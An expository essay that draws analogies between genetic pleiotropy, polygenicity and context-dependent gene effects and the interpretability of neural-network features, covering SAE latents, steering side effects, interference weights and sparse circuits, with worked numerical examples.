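Pleiotropy causes particular trouble for Mendelian randomisation, a method that uses variants to find out whether one trait causes another. People with high cholesterol have more heart disease, but they may also differ in diet, income and much else. A variant that raises cholesterol is a better guide, because people receive it at conception, more or less at random, as if they had joined a clinical trial. If carriers also have more heart disease, cholesterol is probably a cause. Hemani, Bowden and Davey Smith (2018), in *Evaluating the potential role of pleiotropy in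 Mendelian randomization studies*, give the usual estimate of its effect:

causal effect = (variant's effect on outcome) / (variant's effect on exposure)

Here the exposure is cholesterol and the outcome is heart disease. The method relies on vertical pleiotropy, since it assumes the variant affects heart disease only through cholesterol. If the variant also affects heart disease by another route, the formula's estimate of cholesterol's effect will include the effect of that route. *Mendelian randomization for cardiovascular diseases* gives the example of variants associated with both coffee drinking and smoking. An estimate of coffee's effect on the heart based on these variants would partly measure the effect of smoking.

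Hemani and colleagues consider it impossible to prove that pleiotropy is vertical when the only evidence is one variant's GWAS results for the two traits. Researchers can use colocalisation to check whether the same variant is responsible for both associations or whether each comes from a different neighbouring variant. This removes some false conclusions, but a horizontally pleiotropic variant will pass the check.

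Several variants allow a better test. Suppose three of them raise cholesterol by 1, 2 and 4 units, and raise the risk of heart disease by 0.5, 1 and 2 percentage points. The ratio of added risk to added cholesterol is 0.5 each time, as expected if all three act through cholesterol. A fourth variant raises cholesterol by 2 units and risk by 3 points, 2 of which come from a separate effect on blood pressure, so its ratio is 1.5. Cochran's Q is a statistical test for such differences between ratios. A positive result suggests that at least one variant may be acting by another route, though ratios can also differ for other reasons, such as differences between the groups of people studied. The mean of the four ratios is 0.75, which is too high, but the median is still 0.5. Methods based on the median are therefore less sensitive to a few variants like the fourth. Another method, MR-Egger, allows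 the variants' separate effects to have a nonzero average, provided that the size of these effects is unrelated to how strongly the variants affect the exposure (here, cholesterol).

None of these checks helps if all the variants have the same fault. If every variant used for coffee drinking acted on some trait that leads people both to drink coffee and to smoke, the ratios could agree perfectly and still be wrong.

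### Decomposing many traits at once

Some geneticists have stopped trying to interpret one variant or trait at a time, and look for a smaller number of shared components instead. This is the closest that genetics comes to training a feature dictionary. Tanigawa, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Components of genetic associations across 2,138 phenotypes in the UK Biobank*, ran a GWAS for each of 2,138 traits in 337,199 people. They arranged the results in a large table, W, with a row for each trait and a column for each of 235,907 variants, and kept only associations with a p-value below 0.001. Then they used singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, to split the table into three:

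W ≈ U S Vᵀ

Each column of V is a component, a pattern of effects across all the variants. U contains the amount of each component in each trait, and S contains each component's overall weight. Each row of W is rebuilt as a weighted sum of components, much as an SAE rebuilds an activation as a weighted sum of dictionary directions. Traits correspond to inputs, and variants to neurons.

Tanigawa and colleagues captured 41.9% of the variance in the table with 100 components. They labelled the components the way researchers label latents, by looking at what contributed most to each. Measures of body fat made up 61.5% of the second component, and eye measurements made up 80.9% of the fourth. Body mass index was mostly a mixture of the second component (47%) and the first (18%), which concerned fat-free mass.

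The 30th component, the next most important for body mass index, was less tidy, combining fat mass with skin cancer and childhood sunburn. Skin cancer is statistically linked to body mass index, so the component may reflect some real connection, but it looks very like a polysemantic latent. The decomposition also didn't eliminate pleiotropy, since one variant in the gene *FTO* was among the leading contributors to the first, second and fifth components.

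The method tends to produce mixtures because its components must be at right angles to one another. Suppose two biological processes are equally important, and their patterns of effects on two variants are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between these patterns is 0.6, so the method can't return both. Its first component will point along their sum, (1.6, 0.8), and its second along their difference, (0.4, −0.8), so each component mixes the two processes. An SAE's latents don't have to be at right angles, so it could recover the original patterns if they seldom occurred together. It can also have more latents than there are neurons, whereas Tanigawa and colleagues had 100 components for more than 200,000 variants.

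### From polysemantic neurons to polysemantic latents

Interpretability researchers turned to dictionaries because so many neurons are polysemantic. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) shows how this can arise from the way a network computes. Suppose a network must detect when inputs 3 and 6 are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It can connect both inputs to neurons 4 and 10, each of which computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are true and 0 otherwise. Now suppose that neuron 10 also helps to detect inputs 2 and 4. It then responds to two unrelated combinations, and also responds wrongly when only inputs 2 and 3 are true. Neuron 4 stays at zero in that case, so later layers can still distinguish it from inputs 3 and 6 both being true. Adler and colleagues found such codes in small networks trained on logical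 formulas, and suggest that larger networks may use them too.

Neuron 10 resembles a horizontally pleiotropic gene because it contributes to two results through separate pathways. Feature dictionaries were supposed to replace such neurons with units that each have one meaning. They have partly done so, though even the Golden Gate Bridge latent activates weakly on other bridges.

Whether that makes the latent polysemantic depends on which concepts one starts with. Adler and colleagues mention a well-known neuron that responds to pictures of spiders and to the words "Spider-Man", and count these as disparate concepts. Someone else might say that the neuron responds to a single concept, spider-related things. Geneticists have the same difficulty counting traits. Zhang asks whether the lengths of a person's left and right arms are two traits or one, then asks the same about an arm and a leg,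 and concludes that people will answer differently.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs. The inputs that activate a latent are also a set, so every latent has exactly one concept of its own, and it is polysemantic only in relation to the concepts people have names for. A latent that activates on tigers and cars, for example, counts as polysemantic because people have no word for the combination. This definition makes the mismatch between a latent's concept and the named ones measurable, but it doesn't make the latent more useful to someone looking for tigers.

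### Side effects of steering

A latent with a good label can still have several effects. Suppose a dictionary has a coffee direction c and a tea direction t, both of length one, with a cosine of 0.1 between them. A researcher steers by 50 along the coffee direction, replacing the activation x with x + 50c. The reading along the tea direction becomes:

(x + 50c) · t = x · t + 50 × 0.1 = x · t + 5

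Steering for coffee has therefore also raised the tea latent by 5. This hardly matters if the tea latent normally reaches 40, but if it normally reaches 4, the activation now contains more "tea" than almost any ordinary text would produce. Steering for coffee may also activate the tea latent even if steering for tea leaves the coffee latent inactive, because in most SAEs a latent's encoder weights differ from its decoder direction.

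In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Anthropic looked for side effects of steering 29 latents related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. Moderate steering changed the model's answers without much harm to its general abilities, while stronger steering damaged them, sometimes until the model was unusable. Turning up a latent that activated on discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score. It also significantly affected age bias, which would have been hard to predict from the texts that activated the latent. Another latent, related to neutrality, reduced nine kinds of bias at once, which is useful but still an example of pleiotropy.

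The effect on age bias could have arisen through any of the kinds of pleiotropy that geneticists distinguish, although no published work appears to classify steering effects this way. The gender direction may overlap with one for age, which would be horizontal pleiotropy. In vertical pleiotropy, steering may make the model give more weight to stereotypes, which then affect its answers about older people. The label may also be too narrow for a latent that represents bias in general, much as a misdiagnosis can make a variant for one disorder look like a variant for two. Latents can also appear related because their concepts occur in the same texts, just as neighbouring variants can appear related because people inherit them together.

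These explanations are easier to separate in a network than in a person. To test for a vertical effect on lifespan, a geneticist has to find people who already have similar blood pressure. A network researcher can steer the gender latent while holding the age latents at their original values. If age bias still changes, the effect took another route, possibly through a part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. Vertical effects can also pass through the text, because a model takes its own earlier words as input. After a steered model writes a sentence about coffee, that sentence will keep influencing the conversation even if the steering stops.

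Korznikov and colleagues' editing test also measures side effects, because an edit fails if it changes more than the intended fact. For the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, their fully trained dictionary did no better than the one whose directions were kept close to random, so learning better directions did not make the edits more specific in that layer.

Side effects also weaken conclusions about causes, as they do in Mendelian randomisation. Suppose researchers test whether politeness makes a model more likely to accept false claims. They steer with a politeness latent, and the model accepts more false claims. If the latent's direction overlaps with one for uncertainty, the increase may come from uncertainty rather than politeness. To apply the geneticists' check, the researchers could steer with several politeness latents in turn and divide the change in acceptance by the change in politeness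 each time. If the ratios differ widely, at least one latent probably affects acceptance through something other than politeness. Similar ratios would strengthen the conclusion that politeness is the cause, unless all the latents overlap with uncertainty in the same way.

### Would a better dictionary help?

A defender of dictionaries might reply that these are faults of current SAEs, and that a better SAE would give each latent a single effect. This is reasonable for faults in the labels, since a latent that mixes two concepts can split into two in a larger dictionary, and a researcher can replace a label that is too narrow.

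Overlap between directions is harder to remove. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure it with a quantity they call capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. For directions of length one, it is:

capacity of i = 1 / (sum of squared cosines between i and every feature, including i)

In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, any two directions have a cosine of −0.5. Each feature's capacity is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, and the three add up to 2. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions. A dictionary of a million latents in a space of 2,500 dimensions therefore has an average capacity of at most 0.0025, so a latent's squared cosines add up to at least 400 on average. The latent's cosine with itself contributes 1, and the remaining 399, spread over 999,999 other latents, correspond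 to a typical cosine of about 0.02. Steering by 50 would move the reading along a typical other direction by about 1, up or down. Random directions would give almost exactly the same figure, so training can change which latents overlap but cannot lower the overall amount of overlap.

Scherlis and colleagues show that when a network uses all its capacity, its features fall into blocks, and features in different blocks do not interfere with each other. This resembles modular pleiotropy. If the blocks were small, the side effects of steering would be limited to a few latents. In the model they worked out in full, however, the features always formed a single large block.

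Overlap also does no harm between latents that are never active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that takes this into account:

effective interference = cosine × how often both are active × average product of their activations when they are

Two latents with a cosine of 0.5 have no effective interference if they are never active together. A pair with a cosine of 0.1 that is active together on 1% of inputs, with activations of about 10 each, has an effective interference of 0.1 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.1. In experiments on a small language model, Costa and Tolooshams found that SAEs with certain constraints reduced overlap mainly among latents that were active together. So a well-trained dictionary may have little interference on ordinary text. Steering removes this protection because it adds a direction to inputs on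 which the latent would normally be inactive, such as a coffee direction to text about tax law.

A researcher can correct for overlaps she knows about. In the coffee example, steering along c − 0.1t leaves the tea reading unchanged and still raises the coffee reading by 49.5. She can do this for a few directions she cares about, but not for every direction, because no direction in a 2,500-dimensional space is at right angles to 2,500 linearly independent others.

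Vertical effects would remain even with a perfect dictionary. If a model mentions cafés whenever it discusses coffee because it has learned that cafés sell coffee, that connection is part of the network. A better dictionary should make the connection easier to see, not remove it, just as a better map of the sickle-cell mutation's effects would not shorten the list of symptoms.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that splitting latents also has a limit for standard SAEs with ReLU. Each latent activates on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. If inputs about tigers lie between two groups of inputs about other animals, no single boundary can separate them. Two latents together can, if one excludes the group on the left and the other excludes the group on the right, although each latent alone is polysemantic. If the tigers are in two groups with the other animals between them, even a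 combination fails, because any region formed this way that contains both groups also contains everything between them. When combining latents works, it makes the meaning more specific but conflicts with the third premise, because the concept now depends on several units instead of one.

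## One outcome with many causes: polygenicity

Geneticists had reason to doubt the third premise, that a trait has one main cause, long before they could read DNA. Mendel's separate factors explained why pea seeds are either yellow or green, but human height varies continuously. In the early 1900s the biometricians, who studied continuous traits, argued that separate factors could not produce such a smooth range. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) credits the statistician Ronald Fisher with largely settling the dispute in 1918. He showed that separate factors produce a smooth range if many of them affect a trait and each adds a little. Geneticists call such traits polygenic.

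### Adding up small effects

The usual equation for a polygenic trait, the additive model, has the same form as a polygenic score, but with true effects in place of estimates and one extra term:

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ + e

Here y is a person's height above some baseline, each x is a number of copies, and each b is the effect of one copy. The extra term, e, covers everything else, including diet and illness.

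How much a variant contributes to differences between people depends on its frequency as well as its effect. If one version has a frequency of p, each of the two chromosomes a person inherits carries it with probability p, like the toss of a weighted coin. One toss has a variance of p(1 − p), and two independent tosses have twice that. Multiplying the count by the effect b multiplies its variance by b²:

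variance due to one variant = 2p(1 − p)b²

Suppose p is 0.5 and b is 0.02 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of height is 7 cm, each copy adds 1.4 mm, too little to notice. The variant accounts for 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.0004 = 0.0002 of the variance in height, or 0.02%. If 2,000 such variants are inherited independently, together they account for 40%.

In this example, people carry an average of 2,000 height-increasing copies out of a possible 4,000, with a standard deviation of about 32, so two thirds of people have between 1,968 and 2,032. Someone at the top of that range has only 64 more copies than someone at the bottom but would be about 9 cm taller on average, and neither has "a gene for tallness".

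### Height and schizophrenia

Before GWAS, most human geneticists expected even complex traits to depend on a few variants with moderate effects. Boyle and colleagues cite a 1999 study of autistic siblings that inferred "a large number of loci (perhaps ≥15)", a strikingly high figure at the time.

For height, the count has risen with every increase in sample size. Yengo and colleagues re-analysed three earlier GWASs and parts of their own data to measure this growth. The last column of the table gives the share of the genome within 35,000 DNA letters of a SNP that passed the threshold.

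| People of European ancestry | Independent SNPs | Share of genome nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 130,010 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 241,724 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 695,648 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 1,632,839 | 4,867 | 9.7% |
| 2,502,262 | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 4,080,687 | 9,863 | 18.4% |

The 12,111 SNPs from the full sample, which included other ancestries, fall into 7,209 segments that cover about 21% of the genome. Studying more people will probably reveal more SNPs, but with diminishing returns. Increasing the sample from 2.5 million to 4.1 million people added 2,843 SNPs and improved height prediction by less than 2.7 percentage points.

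Yengo and colleagues found that variants within the 7,209 segments accounted for essentially all of the effect of common variants on height in people of European ancestry, and for more than 90% in other groups. Segments around randomly chosen SNPs of similar frequency accounted for only about 27%. These results contradict some geneticists' suggestion that a large enough GWAS would implicate every part of the genome. The height SNPs also cluster near genes whose mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth, including 25 that lie close together near one such gene, *ACAN*.

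Boyle and colleagues had reached more extreme estimates from a smaller GWAS. They estimated that 62% of common SNPs are associated with height, either because they affect it or because people inherit them with a variant that does. They also estimated that more than 100,000 SNPs have effects of their own. The median SNP was associated with a height difference of 0.14 mm, compared with 1.43 mm for the median SNP that passed the significance threshold. They concluded that most 100,000-letter stretches of the genome contain a variant that affects height. That is hard to reconcile with the later finding that four fifths of the genome contributes almost nothing in Europeans, unless the effects there are extremely small. Both results still imply that height has at least thousands of genetic causes.

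The genetics of schizophrenia look similar, although it is a disease rather than a measurement. By 2014 researchers had found 108 regions associated with it. Pritchard (2018), in *Omnigenic architecture of human complex traits*, attributes about 10% of the explained variance to these regions combined. Boyle and colleagues cite an estimate that between 71% and 100% of million-letter stretches of the genome contribute to the disease.

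If schizophrenia came from a fault in a few brain processes, the variants linked to it should concentrate near the genes for those processes. Boyle and colleagues found that they do so only weakly. SNPs near genes active mainly in the brain contributed the most per SNP, but SNPs near genes active in many tissues contributed more in total because there are more of those genes. SNPs near genes active mainly in other tissues contributed little or nothing. Rare mutations with large effects clustered more clearly, in genes for the connections between nerve cells.

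### Core and peripheral genes

Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model to explain why so many apparently irrelevant genes affect a trait. In this model, a limited number of core genes affect the trait directly. For LDL ("bad") cholesterol, these include the genes for the main protein in LDL particles and for the receptor that removes those particles from the blood. Every other gene that is active in the relevant cells is peripheral, and can affect the trait only by changing the core genes' activity. But genes regulate one another through a dense network, so most active genes are only a few steps from a core gene, and a variant that slightly changes one of them will slightly change the core genes' activity too. Since peripheral genes greatly outnumber core genes, their tiny effects can add up to most of the heritability.

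Liu, Li and Pritchard (2018), in *Trans effects on gene expression can drive omnigenic inheritance*, turned this into an equation:

trait = average + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + … + γₘdₘ + e

There are m core genes. For core gene j, dⱼ is the difference between its activity in this person and its average activity, and γⱼ is the effect of that difference on the trait. Peripheral genes do not appear because they affect the trait only by changing the d's.

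Liu and colleagues concluded from existing studies of people, mice, flies and yeast that roughly 30% of the heritable variation in a typical gene's activity comes from variants near the gene. The other 70% comes from variants elsewhere, nearly all with effects too small to detect individually. If the core genes vary independently of one another, about 70% of the trait's heritability also comes from outside the core genes.

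The share is higher if the core genes tend to rise and fall together, because the variance of a sum includes a covariance for every pair of terms. With 100 core genes there are 100 variances but 9,900 covariances. Suppose every γ is 1 and each gene has a genetic variance of 1, of which 0.3 comes from nearby variants. If each covariance is only 0.05, the total is:

100 + 9,900 × 0.05 = 595

Nearby variants contribute 100 × 0.3 = 30 of this, or 5%. The other 95% comes from distant variants, because only they can affect many core genes at once. Weak coordination is therefore enough for peripheral genes to account for nearly all the heritability.

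This works only if genes that rise together also push the trait in the same direction. In the data Liu and colleagues examined, positive and negative genetic correlations between genes were about equally common. If core genes follow the same pattern, and their effects on the trait do not match it, the covariances will cancel and the share will fall back to 70%. Liu and colleagues find coordination plausible but say it needs further study.

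Some peripheral genes have large effects because they regulate many core genes in a coordinated way. A variant near the gene *KLF14*, for example, affects the activity of 385 other genes in fat tissue and is associated with type 2 diabetes. The term "peripheral" therefore describes how a gene acts and gives little indication of the size of its effect.

### Objections to the omnigenic model

Some researchers have objected that the model oversimplifies complex traits and that geneticists should not concentrate on finding core genes, according to *Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction*. Liu and colleagues concede part of the first objection, accepting that biology is probably more complicated than their equation, which assumes that each core gene's effect is proportional to its activity and does not depend on the other core genes.

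One of their own examples supports the second objection. *PCSK9* is an important target for cholesterol drugs. Its protein destroys LDL receptors, so it acts by regulating the product of another gene. It is therefore peripheral under the strict definition, and a search for core genes alone would miss it. Boyle and colleagues had allowed that the difference between core and peripheral genes might be a matter of degree, which fits *PCSK9* better but makes the model harder to test.

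A rival explanation for polygenicity is that many diseases combine several processes. Diabetes depends on blood lipids, body fat and the cells that make insulin, so a variant that affects any of these will affect diabetes. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, a later study from the group that proposed the omnigenic model, accepts this but argues that it can't be the full explanation. Even the blood urate level, a much simpler trait than diabetes, can be hugely polygenic.

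The urate result weakens the rival explanation but doesn't show that regulatory networks are the right one. Evidence from LDL cholesterol gives the network explanation some direct support. Of ten genes that cause single-gene disorders of LDL levels, seven lie in the 57 regions that a GWAS of LDL had found, as one would expect of core genes, yet those regions account for only about 20% of the heritability. To confirm the model, geneticists would have to trace the remaining effects from distant variants through the network to the core genes. Most of those effects are too small to measure, and for most diseases nobody can yet list the core genes. Height and schizophrenia are polygenic whether or not the model is right, since their polygenicity is the observation the model was proposed to explain.

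### Interference weights

Neural networks are also densely connected, and superposition adds connections that serve no purpose. In the earlier triangle of three features in two dimensions, storing the features and reading them back amounts to a set of connections from each feature to each reading:

| | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
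| Feature B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Feature C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Researchers call these nine numbers virtual weights because the network does not store them separately. They are products of the weights it does store. A network with room for all three features would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the six values of −0.5 are a by-product of superposition.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) considers two definitions of such by-products. The first defines interference as the difference between a network's virtual weights and the ideal ones. The second counts a virtual weight as interference if removing it would not increase the network's error. The definitions can give different results, but in the triangle they identify the same six numbers. For instance, when A and B are both present, removing the connection from B to A would correct the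 reading for A from 0.5 to 1.

Olah and colleagues trained toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained the same network twice from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated toy network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have separated the two kinds. They ask readers to treat the note as preliminary and to have low confidence in its claims.

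Interference weights resemble peripheral genes in that both have effects because many things share the same machinery, though neither literature draws the comparison. According to the omnigenic model, the effects of peripheral genes add up to most of a trait's heritability. This doesn't establish that interference accounts for much of what a network does, but researchers can test that by removing weights.

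### Weighing every connection in a small language model

Turner, Wu and Batson did this for a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They replaced its neurons with 4,096 latents from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. Then they calculated the virtual weights connecting the model's tokens, positions, latents and outputs. There were 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of original parameters, because each pair of endpoints had its own weight instead of sharing the same 256 dimensions.

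Turner and colleagues scored each weight for effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without the weight. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when researchers remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. They measured loss in nats, a unit of prediction error. Guessing at random among the model's 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.32 nats per token, and the trained model's loss was 3.38, so all the weights together reduced the loss by 4.94 nats per token.

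In one example, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model nearly always outweigh it. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top places and "E" rose to second.

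A latent's largest weights sometimes indicate what it does. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights predict pieces of Chinese characters. But for a latent that activates at line breaks in computer code, the largest incoming weights came from positions in the text, and a second route from the same positions cancelled their effect. A researcher who explained this latent by its largest weights would have wrongly concluded that it tracks position.

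Most of the weights hardly mattered. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, or 0.2% of the total reduction in loss from all the weights. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07 nats. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model had parameters, the model performed much worse.

Measuring helpfulness directly for every weight would have taken too much computation, so it was measured for a random sample of 7,765. About 48% of these helped on average, though many by amounts too small to distinguish from zero. An estimated 2.43% of the weights supplied 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% supplied 99%. The total harm from harmful weights in the sample was about 8% of the total benefit. The weights with the largest effects were almost all helpful, and in each group of connections the largest helpful effect was at least ten times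 the largest harmful one.

These figures are rough. In the sample, 2.43% is only about 190 weights, and adding up the benefits of single weights ignores what might happen if many were removed together. The scores also come from ordinary text, and a weight that is harmless there might matter a great deal on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help to cause such examples.

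Percentages are a poor basis for judging whether the network is less polygenic than height, because they depend on what else researchers chose to count, and both totals include a great many units that do almost nothing. The 12,111 height SNPs account for nearly all of the contribution of common variants but are less than 1% of the SNPs that Yengo and colleagues tested, so by percentage height is more concentrated than the network. For the network, 2.43% of 331 million weights is about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still too dense to read in these units, and suspect that a better set of units would help more than a better way of filtering weights.

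A model's loss also differs from a trait such as height because it averages over every prediction, whether the text is French, Chinese or computer code. A weight used only for Chinese therefore counts towards the 8 million. The nearest biological equivalent is an organism's success in surviving and reproducing, which nobody expects to depend on one gene. To test the third premise, researchers need to look at a single concept or task.

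### One concept in many dimensions

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) looked for concepts in the individual dimensions of a network's activations, without training a dictionary. They recorded only whether each dimension's value was positive or negative. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals or professions, they found the dimensions whose signs best separated 50 example words from the rest of the vocabulary.

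Then they reversed those signs while the model was running. In four language models this made the words for the concept less likely, but only after they had flipped about 200 to 500 dimensions. Flipping random dimensions, or those belonging to another concept, had no such effect. If each dimension counts as a cause, then each concept has hundreds of causes, none of which has a noticeable effect alone.

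A single latent could produce much the same result. Suppose the coffee direction is spread evenly over 2,500 dimensions, so that each of its entries is 0.02 or −0.02, and suppose the activation points along it. Each dimension supplies 1/2,500 of the coffee reading. Flipping one dimension lowers the reading by 0.08%, which nobody would detect, and flipping 500 lowers it by 40%. The concept has 2,500 tiny causes if one counts dimensions and a single cause if one counts directions. (The sum alone would make the effect grow steadily from the first flip. The delay that Nalagatla and colleagues saw suggests that later layers ignore small changes, much as many geneticists think a disease appears only when a sum of small risks passes a threshold.)

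Genetics allows the same change of units. A polygenic score is a weighted sum over variants, so it is also a direction, and one such score accounts for 40% of the variance in height among Europeans. It is not a gene for height, because no part of a cell computes it. In a network, however, a neuron in the next layer can compute such a sum and respond to the result. A direction can therefore act as a single cause, unlike a polygenic score, provided that the network uses that direction. Showing that it does falls under the first premise, and the count may change again when a larger dictionary splits one latent into several.

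When researchers have counted latents instead of dimensions, they have sometimes found only a few causes. In Templeton and colleagues' Kobe Bryant experiment, for example, five latents stood out, so the outcome still had more than one cause.

### Networks trained to use few connections

A network's outcomes need not have so many causes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI report training language models on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore use only a few inputs and affect only a few others.

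Gao and colleagues gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it when everything outside that part was replaced with its average activation. At the same level of performance, these parts were roughly 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only these parts severely damaged performance on the tasks.

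The quotation task needed just nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that copies information from one place in the text to another) uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type.

In another task, the model had to decide whether a list in the code was nested inside another and so needed two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues found that the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake, and it did in the complete model. This is stronger evidence than a good label because they used the explanation to predict a failure before seeing it.

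Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, who found that small, readable circuits in such models can misrepresent what the model computes.

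If the smaller circuits are faithful, the task doesn't require an ordinary network's many connections. They come from training the network to predict well with limited resources and no reward for simplicity. Biologists have no equivalent experiment, since they can't grow a person whose height depends on nine genes and see what is lost.

### Selection and training

Even if two systems both have outcomes with many causes, the reasons may differ, and the reasons affect what one should expect of a new case. In genetics, natural selection is part of the explanation. Imagine a variant that changes height by half a standard deviation per copy. If it were as common as the variants in the first example, with p = 0.5, it would account for 12.5% of the variance in height. But a variant with such a large effect on the body often does harm, and people who carry it tend to have fewer children, so it stays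 rare. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 it accounts for:

2 × 0.0001 × 0.9999 × 0.25 ≈ 0.00005

That is 0.005% of the variance, a quarter of what a common variant with an effect 25 times smaller explains. Liu and colleagues describe selection as flattening the distribution of heritability, so that the most important genes contribute less than their importance would suggest. A gene essential for growth could contribute nothing to heritability if everyone carries the same working version.

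Training has no such flattening effect. A large weight that improves predictions lowers the loss, so training tends to keep it, and ablation can reveal it. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about their own results. Training strongly pushes the most consequential weights to be helpful, but does little to correct weights that barely affect the output. Small harmful weights survive in both systems because the pressure against them is weak, but large helpful ones are visible only in the network.

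The contrast is partly between methods. A GWAS measures the effects of differences that still exist between people, whereas an ablation removes something that is always there. Liu and colleagues note that large gene-disabling experiments often point to relevant functions much more clearly than GWAS does. A knockout can reveal an essential gene that a GWAS misses because selection has kept damaging variants of it rare.

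The absence of large effects in studies of height and schizophrenia is therefore no reason to expect only small effects from latents, or to distrust an experiment in which ablating one latent removes most of a behaviour. The omnigenic explanation is more relevant to networks because it depends on dense connections, not on selection. It predicts that many units will have slight effects on any outcome, and Turner and colleagues found many such weights. In their model, though, these effects added up to little, whereas in the omnigenic model they add up to most of the heritability.

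All of this comes from one very small network, whose loss was still falling when training stopped. Nobody has measured how the causes of a single behaviour are distributed in a large model. A researcher could start by ablating latents cumulatively, from most to least important, and recording how much of the behaviour remains after one, ten, a hundred and a thousand. A short list of labels may explain the behaviour if it is gone after ten. But if half of the behaviour remains after a thousand, the first latent's label explains little of it, just as the first height gene explains little of the variation in height.

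## Effects that change with context

When researchers ablate a latent, they learn what it does on the inputs they chose. The fourth premise of the strong claim is that the latent would do much the same on other inputs. Geneticists found that the equivalent premise about genes fails for several reasons. A variant's effect can depend on a person's environment, on the other variants they carry, or on something nobody has identified. An estimate of a variant's effect can also fail in a different population, even if the variant acts the same way in both.

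### Diet and phenylketonuria

People with phenylketonuria (PKU) have two faulty copies of the gene for an enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, an amino acid found in most protein. On an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up in their blood and damages the developing brain. *Untreated PKU Patients without Intellectual Disability* (van Vliet, van Wegberg and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1960 series of 466 untreated patients, of whom 64.4% had an IQ below 20 and 0.6% had an IQ above 80.

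Many countries now test newborns for PKU, and affected babies usually start a low-phenylalanine diet within about ten days. O'Sullivan, Tomazos and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*, reviewed studies of people treated early. In 11 groups of children, the mean IQ ranged from 94 to 104. PKU shows that an environment can greatly change a gene's effect, even though the claim that stress brings out the effect of the serotonin variant did not hold up.

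*From observational to dynamic genetics* describes PKU as having gone from 100% to 0% heritable, which overstates what the diet achieves. Treated children still averaged 5 to 13 IQ points below the siblings or healthy children they were compared with. Those who kept to the diet averaged 97 to 107, compared with 88 to 96 for those who gave it up, although families who manage such a strict diet may differ in other ways. Each four-week delay in starting treatment also lowers IQ by about four points.

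### Carriers who stay well

Some people with PKU escape intellectual disability even without early treatment. Van Vliet and colleagues looked for living people like this and found 16, all with very high levels of phenylalanine in their blood. Many had other problems, such as tremors, headaches or anxiety.

In one Dutch family, a two-year-old boy with PKU was developing slowly and scored 33 on a developmental test where the average is 100. His elder sister was then found to have PKU too, at the age of eight. She had slightly more phenylalanine in her blood than he did, but her intelligence was normal. Affected siblings usually inherit the same two faulty copies of the gene, so the mutations can't explain the difference. One hypothesis is that less phenylalanine reaches the brain in some patients. But researchers who examined 13 patients with reduced uptake found no variants in the gene for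 the main protein that carries phenylalanine into the brain.

Penetrance (the share of carriers who show the trait) can be incomplete. Kingdom and Wright (2022) report in *Incomplete Penetrance and Variable Expressivity* that in samples of the general population, penetrance averages 60% or lower for most single-gene conditions. Earlier estimates were often higher because they came from clinics and affected families. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 carriers are ill, and a clinic tests 90% of the ill carriers but only 5% of the healthy ones. It will test 270 ill carriers and 35 healthy ones, and estimate penetrance at 89% instead of 30%. Population studies can underestimate penetrance because their volunteers tend to be healthier than average.

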